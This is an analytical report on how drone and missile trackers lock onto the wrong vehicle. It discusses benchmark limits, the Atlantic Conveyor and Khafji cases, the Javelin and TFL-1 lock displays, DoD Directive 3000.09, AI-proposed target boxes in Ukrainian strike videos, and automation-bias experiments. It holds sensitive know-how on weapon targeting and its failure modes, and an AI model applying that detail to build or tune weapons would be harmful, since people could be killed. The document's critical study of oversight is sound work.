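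This test counts even the slightest overlap as success, so a tracker that never fails it may still have drifted a long way. Errors also matter less in the videos than in an attack. Whoever filmed them kept the target in view, and Borne and colleagues point out that a lost tracker can return to it by chance. On a drone that steers by its tracker, an error also turns the camera, so the right truck may leave the picture within a second or two, leaving the tracker no chance to recover.

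Research on traffic monitoring comes closer to measuring swaps. Its trackers follow every vehicle in a scene and give each a number, and an identity switch occurs when a vehicle's number changes. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) explains that this happens often in aerial video because vehicles look small and alike, drive close together, and disappear behind bridges, trees and buildings. On UAVDT, a set of aerial traffic videos, the paper's new tracker made 58.7 percent fewer identity switches than DeepSORT, a widely used older tracker, but did not eliminate them.

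A count of identity switches combines two failures that would have quite different results in a weapon. The tracker may fail to recognise a car that has passed under a bridge and give it a new number, or it may swap the numbers of two cars. The first is a failed re-acquisition and might end the attack, but the second would send the weapon to the wrong car. The count therefore can't be converted into a rate of wrong hits.

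Researchers also tend to publish examples that favor their own trackers. *HDST-GNN* (2026) shows a popular tracker, ByteTrack, making frequent identity switches after an occlusion and a change of altitude, while the new system keeps the same identity number on each object. But two of the clips shown are the ones where the new system improved most over another older tracker. When its designers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the number of identity switches followed no consistent pattern.

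Another limitation is that the widely used VisDrone videos restart vehicle numbering in each clip, so the same number in two clips refers to different vehicles. The videos can test whether a tracker keeps following a car within one clip. But *VisDrone-ReID* (2026) points out that, without conversion, they can't test whether software would recognise that car after a longer gap, such as on a drone's second pass.

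*UAUTrack* (2025) compares trackers on thermal videos of small drones in the air. Several lost the target or drifted off it when it moved fast, appeared in too little detail, or had nearly the same temperature as its background. The last of these is called thermal crossover. Most recent thermal tests also track small drones in the air, so they are more relevant to interceptors than to attacks on trucks.

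A tracker's measured accuracy can vary greatly with the choice of test. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of methods for detecting and tracking drones, lists accuracies of about 80, 70, 66 and 50 percent for one 2024 thermal tracker on four sets of videos from the same series of competitions. *Edge-Aware Thermal Infrared UAV Swarm Tracking* (2026) finds that standard tests for tracking several drones at once are still scarce and that researchers often use their own videos and scoring rules.

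Guidance research often measures how well the camera or aircraft stays pointed at whatever the tracker has found, rather than whether the tracker has found the right object. Liou and Cheng (2026), in *Autonomous Tracking and Terminal Guidance of Moving Targets for Fixed-Wing UAVs*, define the error of their camera controller as *e* = *s* − *s\**, where *s* is the target's position in the image and *s\** is the centre. This is a sensible measure of steering, but *s* comes from a box that software has drawn around an object. If the box moves to the wrong truck, the controller centres that truck and the error falls to zero, so a graph of the error could look perfect throughout an attack on the wrong vehicle.

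### The Exocets that hit Atlantic Conveyor

Missiles hit the wrong targets long before they used neural networks. On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired Exocet anti-ship missiles at a group of British ships around the aircraft carriers Hermes and Invincible. The missiles hit Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship carrying helicopters and supplies, and twelve people aboard died.

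An Exocet, like a Harpoon, searches for its target by radar near an expected position, while an FPV drone follows a picture, but both have to find the right object again. The British defence minister Peter Blaker told Parliament that the Exocets "failed to acquire a warship" and locked onto Atlantic Conveyor at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983). He also said that the ships had fired chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that create false targets.

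The most detailed public reconstruction is by Brooks (2022), in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?*. Gordon Brooks, who served as an officer on Atlantic Conveyor, used the official Board of Inquiry report, ships' logs and witnesses' recollections. In his account, the pilots saw two large ships behind a small one on their radar and chose the largest, probably Hermes. The seekers switched on about five miles from where Hermes should have been. They probably locked briefly onto chaff, lost it, and searched again. By then Hermes had her bow toward the missiles, which made her look smaller on radar, while Atlantic Conveyor was side-on to them.

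At the speed Brooks gives, about ten miles a minute, the missiles would have covered those last five miles in half a minute. In that time they probably acquired something, lost it, and then acquired a ship the pilots had not chosen.

The Board of Inquiry found that Atlantic Conveyor had turned because Hermes directly ordered her to. The planned defence was to point her stern at the missiles. Brooks suspects that someone garbled an instruction to turn 40 degrees to port into an order to steer a course of 040 degrees, though the inquiry made no such finding. The witnesses he asked denied that anyone had sacrificed the ship on purpose.

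People still disagree about which ship the pilots meant to hit. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the group, thought they had probably fired at the frigate Ambuscade, the first warship they came across. Brooks makes a better case for Hermes, since the pilot he cites described choosing the largest of three ships. The crew of Hermes also reported that evening that two Exocets had been fired at their ship, according to the catalogue entry for the Ministry of Defence's *Falklands* situation report. On either account, the missiles hit a ship that nobody had selected. They had only an expected position and an approximate size for the target, and Atlantic Conveyor matched both closely enough.

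Five days later, Argentina fired its last air-launched Exocet at the carriers. According to the Royal Naval Association's *30 May*, the missile's radar picked up the frigate Avenger instead, then chaff drew the missile away and it fell into the sea.

### The Maverick at Khafji

The second case involves a missile much more like the Javelin, the infrared Maverick, which the pilot locks onto a target in the seeker's image before launch. On the night of 29–30 January 1991, during fighting around the Saudi town of Khafji, an American A-10 fired one at an Iraqi target. The missile instead hit a US Marine light armoured vehicle and killed seven Marines.

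The investigation's most important finding, reported in the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in the Persian Gulf, 1990-1991*, was that the vehicle was about 6,000 metres from the pilot's intended target. That source doesn't explain how the missile came to hit the vehicle, and other accounts give different causes.

| Source | Explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Early Pentagon statement | Misidentification, with similar Iraqi vehicles close by |
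| Time | The vehicle's hot exhaust diverted the missile |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | The missile apparently lost its lock and went astray |
| Lawsuit by six of the families | The manufacturer, Hughes Aircraft, built the missile negligently |

The Pentagon statement, which survives in *KIA Incident* on the veterans' website Pop Smoke, doesn't fit the finding well. Two vehicles six kilometres apart aren't close enough to confuse in the way the statement describes. The account in Time has a similar problem. It places the Marine vehicle between the aircraft and an Iraqi tank that was exchanging fire with Marines using TOW missiles. A TOW had a maximum range of 3.75 kilometres, so the tank was probably much less than six kilometres from the Marines.

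Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* attributes the strike to a lost lock, which is easier to reconcile with the distance. A missile that lost its target and flew on would be unlikely to hit a vehicle in the desert by chance, so it may well have locked on to the Marines' hot vehicle. But a fault could also have sent it off course, and the public evidence isn't good enough to show which happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Families Sue Hughes Over Gulf War Deaths* reports the families' claim of negligence, which is an allegation rather than a finding.

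The families learned little. The widow of Corporal Stephen Bentzlin told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the government first wrote to her that enemy fire had killed him. She later received few details of how or why the missile hit the vehicle, and she said, "I don't think we'll ever really know."

Keeping a person in control wouldn't have prevented all such deaths. About an hour earlier, near the same place, a Marine unit hit another Marine vehicle with a TOW and killed four men. A TOW gunner who mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one will guide the missile accurately to it. The following month, missiles from an Apache helicopter killed two American servicemen. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) concluded that human error was the primary cause.

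### The missing field data

These cases are public largely because the missiles hit people or ships that someone had to account for. If a missile destroys an enemy tank next to the one that was marked, the error kills no one on the attacker's side and usually leads to no inquiry. The known cases therefore can't show how common wrong acquisitions are.

Published hit rates for lock-on FPV drones don't count wrong acquisitions separately. There are also no public figures for how often a second vehicle of the same type is in view during an attack, which would help estimate the risk from benchmark results. The tracker's record of where it placed its frame would reveal many of the errors, but that record is normally lost on impact unless the drone transmits it.

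Manufacturers could learn a good deal without combat data by flying inert drones at one of two identical trucks, letting the trucks pass behind buildings and each other, and counting how often the drone reaches the right one. The published demonstrations are easier. NORDA's test, for example, used a single SUV with no other traffic. Some companies may have run harder tests privately, but buyers and the public have no results to examine.

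Combat video is weak evidence of why a weapon changed course. In January 2024, a Lancet-3 turned away from an armoured vehicle. Its tracker may have drifted onto the background, switched to another object, or lost the target and resumed on something else. The footage shows the turn, but to explain it we would need to know what the tracker was matching in the frames just before.

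## What lock displays tell the operator

An operator can stop a wrong attack only if something on the screen reveals the error. Most guided weapons signal lock in some way, such as with a frame that stops flashing, a tone, a colour or a word like "ENGAGE". These signals are usually reliable for judging the tracker's state, but much less reliable for identifying what it is following.

### Fitting the gates

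A track gate is the frame on a display that marks the part of the image the tracker is following. On the Javelin, the gates are the four corners of a box with open sides. According to FDA, Inc.'s *Introduction to engineering of Javelin anti-tank close combat missile system*, a course that reprints the US Army's manual, they appear when the gunner activates the seeker and flash to show that it is working but has not locked. The gunner moves the sides in or out until the box fits the vehicle, then commands the lock. Flashing crosshairs appear over the middle of the target. Once the seeker locks, the gates and crosshairs turn solid.

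A failed lock has no warning light of its own. The gunner has to notice that the gates have not turned solid.

The fit matters because the gates define the part of the picture that the tracker treats as the target. If the gates are too large, they include some road or hedge, and the tracker may stay locked on that when the vehicle moves. If they are too small, they enclose only a patch of hull, which may look much like other patches nearby. Gates set off to one side have both problems. In each case the gates may still turn solid if the area inside them stands out enough. The manual illustrates gate adjustment separately for bunkers and for helicopters seen from the front and from the side, presumably because these shapes fill a rectangle differently.

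The gunner judges the fit on a thermal image, which lacks much of the detail visible to the naked eye. According to the U.S. Army's draft appendix on infrared, the hottest objects appear bright green and the coldest black, so a tank with its engine running shows a bright engine compartment and a dark hull. A flag or number painted on the side may be barely visible.

This screen may also fail to show another soldier's designation. At night, a platoon leader can point out a vehicle with an infrared beam that soldiers see through night-vision goggles. The Javelin's sights use a different part of the infrared band and do not show the beam. A gunner who has seen it through goggles must find the same vehicle in the sight without the beam to mark it. If the gunner picks a neighbouring vehicle by mistake, the seeker can lock onto it just as well, and the gates will look the same.

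### What solid gates rule out

Suppose a gunner wants to hit the left of two similar tanks, and the gates have just turned solid. This means the tracker has found something with enough contrast to follow. For the attack to be right, the object must also be the left tank, the tank must be an enemy's, and attacking it must be lawful, but the seeker measures none of these three conditions.

| What the gunner needs to know | Where the evidence comes from | What solid gates add |
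| --- | --- | --- |
| The tracker has something to follow | The seeker's image | This is what they show |
| It is the tank the gunner chose | Comparing the seeker's view with the sharper sight | The position of the box, which the gunner must still check |
| The tank belongs to the enemy | The sharper sight, reports, knowledge of who is where | Nothing |
| Attacking it is lawful | The surroundings, the people nearby, the orders in force | Nothing |

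Bayes' rule makes the second row more exact. If the chance of solid gates is *a* when the box is on the right object and *b* when it is on a wrong one, then seeing solid gates multiplies the odds that the box is on the right object by *a*/*b*.

Suppose the gunner is 90 percent sure of having boxed the left-hand tank, which is odds of nine to one. If the only likely mistake is having boxed the identical tank beside it, the seeker will lock equally often on either, so *a*/*b* is one and the gunner should still be 90 percent sure after the gates turn solid. If the likely mistake is having boxed a patch of cooling rock, the seeker might lock 95 percent of the time on the tank and 10 percent on the rock. A lock then raises the odds to about 86 to one, or nearly 99 percent.

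These figures are invented, but they show which errors a lock indicator can catch. A lock is good evidence that the operator marked a distinct object, but almost no evidence that they marked the right one of two similar objects. Marking the wrong object is the more dangerous error because there may be people in it.

The gunner can see what is inside the box as well as whether it is flashing, and this is the best argument for a visual gate. But the gunner is then identifying the target by eye, and would have to do this whether or not the gates were solid. NORDA's test pilot had to do the same when the software offered him a lock on his own van.

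The Army's manual says the gates turn solid after the seeker "locks on the target". This wording assumes that the gunner has put the box around the target, and makes it easy to miss that the seeker locks on whatever is in the box.

### Tones, cockpit screens and colours

A heat-seeking Stinger forms no image, so its gunner follows the aircraft through a simple sight and listens for a tone that changes when the seeker picks up enough heat. The gunner can keep watching the aircraft while listening, which helps when it crosses the sky in seconds. But the tone doesn't show where the heat is coming from, so if two aircraft are close together, the gunner has to infer from the aim which one the seeker has detected.

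The Stinger also has separate identification equipment that sends a radio query to the aircraft. A friendly aircraft with a working transponder replies with the correct code, so the gunner gets one signal about lock and another about identity. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence could come from an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Still, the design separates lock from identity, which a single "locked" light tends to conflate. Trucks and tanks seldom carry equipment that could answer such a query.

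With an imaging missile such as the Maverick, the pilot sees the seeker's picture on a cockpit screen, with markings that show where the seeker is pointed. This display is more like the Javelin's gates than an audio tone. The A-10s of 1991 had no thermal sight of their own, so their pilots often searched for targets at night through the missile's narrow view. Unlike a Javelin gunner, they identified a target and locked onto it using much the same picture, so a detail missing during identification was also missing during lock-on.

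TFL-1 shows its mode by colour. According to UAS Vision, green means manual tracking, red means AI targeting and blue means a neural-network mode tuned for armoured targets. A pilot who misreads the colour and thinks the software has taken over may let go of the stick too early.

Blue is the easiest colour to misread. It shows that the pilot has chosen software meant for armour, but a pilot might think it identifies the object in the frame as armour. Blue carries some information about the type of object if the software refuses to lock onto anything but armour, and none if the software only tracks armour better. Neither version would distinguish a Russian armoured vehicle from a Ukrainian one of the same Soviet design.

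The meanings of colours also vary between weapons. On the Javelin's status lights, green means that a function is in order and the gunner may proceed, amber means caution, and red means an emergency or a fault that prevents launch. On TFL-1, red is the normal colour while an attack is under way, so soldiers who use both weapons have to learn to read red in opposite ways. Roughly one man in twelve has trouble telling red from green, so some pilots would have trouble reading a display that relied on colour alone.

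### Whether operators catch a wrong lock

Hit counts are a poor measure of how well operators read these displays. For example, UAS Vision reports that the TFL-1 module hit in all 10 trial launches, but in about half of the first 20 combat uses by Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade. The samples are small, but the difference is unlikely to be luck. If the chance of a hit had been the same in trials and combat, there would have been less than a 1% chance of all ten misses occurring in combat.

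A pilot who had seen only the trials could reasonably have concluded that red means a hit. If the module had locked on every combat flight, that pilot would have been wrong about half the time. But the published counts don't show how many of the ten misses followed a lock. Some pilots may have lost the link before marking anything. Others may have carried on after the frame settled on the wrong object, or noticed the error and turned away. In that last case the display would have worked, but the flight would still be counted as a miss.

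An experiment would have to create wrong locks on purpose and record how operators responded. The Army already owns suitable equipment in the Javelin's indoor trainer, which combines real thermal imagery with three-dimensional models of moving targets and has a separate instructor station with a monitor. In some runs, the software could put solid gates around the vehicle next to the assigned one. The instructor would then count how often gunners broke the lock before firing.

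Counting how often operators reject correct locks would be just as important as counting how often they catch wrong ones. Suppose 2 percent of 1,000 locks are on the wrong object, and operators catch 80 percent of those but also reject 5 percent of the correct ones. They stop 16 attacks on the wrong object and 49 on the right one. About three quarters of their interventions are mistaken, even though they are fairly good at the task. If commanders tell operators this after every mission, they may well stop intervening, and the 16 attacks on the wrong object would go ahead along with the 49 correct ones.

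Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. It is more likely when errors are rare, because an operator who has seen 49 good locks in a row has little reason to study the fiftieth. The Javelin's display also adds some time pressure. One light flashes when the battery and coolant have about 30 seconds left, and another when the missile's electronics are close to overheating, after which the missile shuts down within 30 seconds. These warnings are useful, but they add pressure to fire soon, and the display has no light that prompts the gunner to look at the vehicle again.

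Training could offset some of this. FDA, Inc. reproduces a ten-day, 80-hour training schedule for Javelin gunners, while new operators can reportedly learn TFL-1 in about ten seconds. These times aren't directly comparable, because TFL-1 users already know how to fly and the Javelin course covers much more than the display. Ten seconds is probably enough to learn which switch does what, but it is too short to see a convincing lock fail even once, since the final approach alone can take 20 seconds.

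### The Directive's interface requirements

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 also sets requirements for the operator's interface. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by making clear which actions are theirs and which the system will perform. It must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. These rules cover semi-autonomous as well as autonomous weapons, so a lock-on drone in American service would have to meet them.

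The Directive's requirements are a reasonable standard for judging all of these systems, even though the Javelin is older than the Directive and the Ukrainian modules fall outside it.

| Display | Who does what | Feedback on status | Activating and deactivating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Javelin | Mostly clear, with separate triggers for locking and firing | Detailed, with gates, crosshairs and 14 status lights, but only until launch | Clear before launch, impossible afterwards |
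| Underdog | Clear, since the pilot marks, selects "pixel lock" and sees "ENGAGE" | Good while the video lasts | The test pilot took back control repeatedly, with a working link |
| TFL-1 | Clear if the pilot knows the colours | Shows the mode and confirms the lock | The pilot hands over with a command; taking back control needs a link |

The Javelin scores slightly lower in the first column because one of its switches has two functions. In the night sight it changes brightness and contrast, and in the seeker's view the same movements resize the gates. A gunner who forgets which view is on the screen could resize the gates while trying to improve the image, though most would probably notice the change.

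All three do fairly well against the requirement, but the requirement has a weakness. "System status" means the condition of the weapon, so a display could meet the requirement in full while the gates were on the wrong tank. All 14 of the Javelin's lights concern the sights, the missile, the batteries or the chosen mode of attack.

The Directive can also be read more strictly. It says the three requirements serve "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets", and an operator who can't tell which of two trucks the tracker is locked onto can hardly make an informed decision. It also calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit. A ground station that saved the picture at the moment of handoff, with the frame in place, would at least let someone check later what the pilot had marked. But an official testing a product will find it much easier to confirm that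 a status light works than that a decision was informed.

Displays would be more useful if they also outlined the tracker's second choice when it was a close one. The second outline would warn the pilot that the tracker might jump to the other vehicle, which is the error a solid gate is worst at revealing. It would clutter the screen in a busy street, and it would not show who was in either vehicle.

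Autonomous weapons also get more checking than semi-autonomous ones. Three senior officials must verify that an autonomous weapon's interface meets these requirements before the weapon is fielded. For a purely semi-autonomous weapon, the military department or command that develops it does the checking. The lighter process is defensible because a person chooses the target, but that person chooses it and confirms the lock on the same screen, so the safety of these weapons depends unusually heavily on the display.

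The Directive's definition of failure lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the possible causes, along with software errors and jamming, so a misread display isn't treated simply as the operator's fault. If trained gunners keep taking solid gates as proof that they have the right target, the developer has a defect to fix.

### When the picture goes

Solid gates on a Javelin gunner's screen show the seeker's lock only up to launch. Before launch, the missile sends its seeker image to the screen through an electrical connector on the tube. Afterwards, the gunner can watch the tank through the launch unit's own sight, but nothing shows whether the missile is still following it.

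On a drone, the pilot can still see the lock display after the handoff, but only while the video lasts. If the link fails five seconds into a 23-second approach, the pilot has no indicator for the remaining 18 seconds. If the goggles keep the last good frame on screen, a square around a truck and the word "ENGAGE" may still be visible, but they no longer show the current state of the lock. A blank screen is safer in this respect because nobody could mistake it for a current lock.

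When the video cuts out, the pilot can't tell from that alone whether the drone hit the truck, hit a tree or lost its signal to jamming. A pilot who saw a good lock a few seconds earlier will be tempted to assume it hit the truck.

A workable reading of transparent feedback on status is that the operator needs feedback for as long as he can still act on it. Requiring feedback until impact would exclude all fire-and-forget munitions, which the Directive allows. A Javelin gunner can act until he deliberately squeezes the trigger, but a drone pilot loses that ability whenever the link fails, which may be a second after lock or never. The pilot therefore has to treat the check at handoff as the last one, even on a module that allows an abort.

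The display could still help before the link is lost. The requirement to show which actions the system will perform ought to cover whether the drone flies on, searches again or breaks off the attack if it loses both the link to its pilot and its lock on the target. A pilot who knows that the drone will search again has good reason not to lock onto one truck in a column, because it might then pick a different truck.

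A pilot who notices a wrong lock can prevent the hit only if the link lasts long enough to abort the attack. If pilots notice 80 percent of wrong locks, and the link lasts long enough to abort half of those attacks, they prevent 40 percent of the wrong hits. A better display can help pilots notice more wrong locks, but jamming and terrain largely determine how long the link lasts.

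## Targets proposed by the machine

With a basic lock-on module, the pilot searches the video and marks whatever looks like a target. On some newer drones, the software also searches the video and draws a box around each object that resembles a truck, a tank or a gun, and the operator picks one to attack. These boxes appear before anyone has designated a target, unlike a track gate, which shows what the tracker is following after lock.

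### The Azov videos

The 1st Azov Corps of Ukraine's National Guard has published strike videos that show the operator's view. The German newspaper Bild analysed a set from the Dobropillia area in December 2025, and benborges.xyz's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* summarises the findings. The display puts green boxes around possible targets and purple boxes around objects the software has already recognised. Once the operator approves an attack with the cursor, the display highlights the target in red. The software can follow several objects at once, and the operator can set priorities among them.

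In April 2026 Bild reported that Azov was using the Hornet, the fixed-wing drone from the makers of the Bumblebee, against trucks up to 65 kilometres inside Russian-held territory. Khomenko writes in *Ukraine Deploys Ex-Google CEO–Backed AI Hornet Drones Against Russian Logistics* that the drone's software identifies, classifies and ranks objects, and an operator connected to it through Starlink satellites approves one. Rozouvan reported that the Bumblebee divides the work between software and operator in much the same way.

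The red box is the only visible trace of a human decision in the Azov videos, and accounts differ over what it means. According to Bild, it means that a person has approved the target. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 investigation, describes it as marking the drone's potential target, which may mean only that the software has detected something. The manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, would not comment on how the drone is piloted, and the Ukrainian army did not answer France 24's questions.

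In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an Azov drone officer said that units divide the roads into sections and send drones to hunt along them. Intelligence staff set the priorities, such as a type of vehicle carrying a type of cargo, and crews pick out targets using both the software and the operator's own eyes. The officer said that the software could recognise a vehicle's type and attack it with no operator involved, but that Azov's policy leaves the decision "exclusively" to the operator. Sergey Sumlenny, a Berlin-based analyst, gave Bild a practical reason for such a policy: the front is so chaotic that a drone attacking by itself might hit friendly equipment.

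### Finding, choosing and approving

Kateryna Bondar explained in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025) that a chip on the drone analyses the video, so the operator "already sees pre-analyzed information". How much this changes the operator's role depends on which decisions the operator still makes.

| Operator's act | Who notices the object | What the operator decides | When the operator has really selected it |
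| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a target | The operator | Whether anything in view is a target, and which object | The mark picks out that object |
| Choosing among boxes | The software | Which box to attack, or none | Something about the object itself was the reason for taking it |
| Approving a single box | The software | Yes or no | The operator would have refused if the box had held a bus |

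A crew may do all of these on one flight. Under US policy, drawing boxes around possible targets doesn't make a drone autonomous as long as an operator selects what it attacks.

Suppose intelligence has asked for fuel tankers, the software draws boxes around five vehicles on a road, and the operator attacks the tanker. The operator has selected the target in the full sense, and has arguably made a better-informed choice than a pilot who attacks the only truck he can find. An operator who clicks on the nearest box has chosen an object without judging it. An operator who ranks tankers first, then lets the software attack the top of the list, has selected only a kind of object.

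Approval of a single box is the hardest case to judge, because the click looks the same whether or not the operator checked anything. It matters whether the operator would still have approved the box if it had been around something else. A video of a successful strike can't show this, but some facts about the display and the situation make it easier to assess.

One test is whether the operator could have attacked something outside the boxes. The reports on the Azov display don't mention whether the cursor works there. If it doesn't, the software has fixed the list of options and the operator only picks from it. The test concerns who controls the attack and has little to do with safety, since people in a truck that no one can select are safer.

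It matters more whether the operator had evidence beyond the box. An enthusiast quoted in Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026) calls the technology "super" because the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square on it when you may not even see it. This is useful for finding objects, but an operator who approves an attack at that moment knows only that the software boxed something. The box is harmless if it prompts the pilot to fly closer and look.

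The operator also needs time to refuse. The Hornet can strike at 200 kilometres an hour. If its software boxed a truck from one kilometre, the average recognition range that CSIS gives for combat, and the drone flew straight at it at that speed, the operator would have 18 seconds. A drone on patrol probably flies more slowly and can circle back, so an operator with one drone may well have longer. But the Azov officer said one advantage of the software is that a unit can launch several drones at once. If three of them showed one operator a box at the same moment, the operator would have to split the 18 seconds, leaving six for each.

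In Bild's description, the drone attacks only if the operator approves. This helps because an operator who runs out of time only misses the chance to hit a truck. If the drone attacked unless someone objected, it would go ahead when time ran out, even though nobody had judged the target.

### Why one box in three can be wrong

Even a good detector can draw many wrong boxes when most of the objects in view are harmless. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 100 objects, of which 10 are military. The detector boxes 90 percent of the military objects and 5 percent of the rest. On average it draws 9 correct boxes and 4.5 wrong ones, so one box in three is wrong, even though it classifies 94.5 percent of the objects correctly.

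In general, if a share *p* of the objects is military, and the detector boxes a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the others, the proportion of boxes that are wrong is

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With the same detector, the answer depends heavily on where the drone is flying.

| Military objects per 100 | Correct boxes | Wrong boxes | Share of boxes that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
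| 50 | 45 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 73% |

This matters for the Hornet because crews have been flying it deeper. France 24 examined 13 videos of its strikes and placed nine of them more than 80 kilometres behind the front. In May 2026 Azov flew a Hornet over the edge of occupied Mariupol. Most vehicles close to the fighting are probably military, but in a city civilians drive too. A crew used to the front could therefore trust the boxes too much when flying further back, even if the software hasn't changed.

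Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that Avengers Labs, a platform for training military AI, detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment shown in the army's video streams and takes 2.2 seconds for each piece. The ministry doesn't give a false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate what share of detections are wrong, so the rates in this example are invented. If 10 of 100 objects are military, a detector might find 70 percent of them and also mark 5 percent of the other objects as military. In that case, 39 percent of its detections would be wrong. If it marked only one in 200 of the other objects, the share would fall to 6 percent.

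Some software shows a percentage with each box. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, demonstrated such a display for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Some vehicles in the foreground reached 90 percent, and those in the background had lower scores. These scores normally reflect how well an object matches what the network learned in training. Unless the designers have corrected for it, the scores don't account for how many civilian trucks use a particular road, so a score of 90 percent can't be read as a 90 percent chance that the vehicle is military.

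An operator can greatly reduce the share of approvals that are wrong, but only by telling correct boxes from wrong ones. Suppose the operator in the original example refuses 80 percent of the wrong boxes and 10 percent of the correct ones. That leaves 8.1 correct approvals and 0.9 wrong ones, so one approval in ten is wrong instead of one in three. If the operator instead refuses half of the boxes at random, the drone makes half as many attacks, but one in three is still wrong. A high refusal rate therefore does not prove that the operator is selecting carefully.

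### Puddles, trucks and people

Heorhii Volkov, the Khartia Brigade drone commander, told CEPA that the software often fails in cluttered surroundings, such as among trees. It sometimes mistakes puddles with a metallic glint for vehicles, so operators have to double-check its automatic locks. His unit flies these drones in combat and has no obvious reason to exaggerate their faults, so his account is some of the better public evidence on recognition errors, though it doesn't include any counts.

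If the software marks a puddle as a target, a pilot who looks at the picture will usually recognise it, and a pilot who misses the mistake wastes only a drone. Marking a civilian truck is a worse mistake and harder to spot. Bild's videos show strikes on Kamaz and Ural trucks, but civilians drive Kamaz trucks too, so recognising the model correctly doesn't establish who is using the truck. An attentive operator will refuse nearly all of the 4.5 wrong boxes in the example if they are all puddles, but may refuse hardly any if they are all delivery trucks.

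The operator learns even less from a box around a person because, as Bondar told the Kyiv Independent, the software can't distinguish a soldier from a civilian. The operator alone has to determine who the person is. A box around a tank at least marks something that civilians don't drive, although the tank could be friendly.

The operator may be no more able to answer it, since the picture comes from the same cheap camera. The operator then needs other evidence, such as video from a second drone that watched the person leave a dugout, or a weapon that becomes visible as the drone gets closer. Without such evidence, approving the box is a guess and can hardly satisfy the legal duty to verify a target.

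### Experiments on deferring to software

Whether operators reject the machine's wrong target boxes depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too readily, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and participants' self-confidence also affected the results.

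If soldiers behave similarly, a crew with a day's training on a new module may be in the worst position, because they know enough to trust it but have not often seen it fail. This is only a guess, since the participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, studies a task closer to the drone operator's. Participants in a simulation judged whether images showed enemies or civilians, and then heard a robot agree or disagree. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their decision in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially.

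The participants had formed their own view before the robot gave its advice. A drone operator sees the box before the object, or at the same time, and may never form an independent view. The experiment could therefore understate the problem for displays like Azov's. It could also overstate it, because its images were deliberately ambiguous and many trucks on a road are not.

Professional experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists an AI system's suggested classification for each scan. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 percent. Drone pilots work with less clear images than radiologists do and may also face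 jamming.

Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to solve the problem completely either. In a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI diagnosed written cases with a chatbot's help. Those who received some deliberately wrong advice scored 73 percent, against 85 percent for those who received only sound advice. Diagnosis is very different from targeting, so the trial is better evidence of the limits of training in general than of how often a pilot would approve a wrong box.

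No published experiment appears to have tested drone crews with false boxes, but a unit could learn a good deal just by logging every box its software offers and whether the operator approves it.

### The case that selection is only nominal

A sceptic could put these points together into an argument that an operator who picks from boxes selects targets in name only:

1. The software decides which objects the operator considers.
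2. The operator has little evidence about those objects apart from the boxes, and little time to get more.
3. The operator therefore approves boxes at about the same rate whether they are right or wrong.
4. If a decision would have been the same whatever was in the box, the operator hasn't selected the target.

The claim about what the operator considers is only partly true. Azov's staff choose the road and the type of cargo before the drone takes off, and its operators also look for targets themselves. A person can also make a real choice among options someone else found. A commander who picks a target from a scout's report has still selected it, provided he or she can question the scout or send someone to look again.

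The lack of evidence and time is more serious, but it varies from one attack to the next. An operator with a working satellite link, one drone and a large fuel tanker in the picture has plenty of evidence, while one with a breaking signal and a box around a few pixels has almost none. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels in size, so the software is more likely to be wrong when the operator is also less able to check it.

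The experiments make it plausible that operators approve right and wrong boxes at similar rates when objects are ambiguous, but Volkov's account suggests that his crews do catch the puddles. The final premise seems correct but is easy to misapply. An operator who approves 99 boxes out of 100 may be careless, or may be using very accurate software on a road with many tanks.

The argument is strongest where the operator approves a single box around a distant vehicle or an unidentified person, but it is weak where the operator compares several clear objects and can wait.

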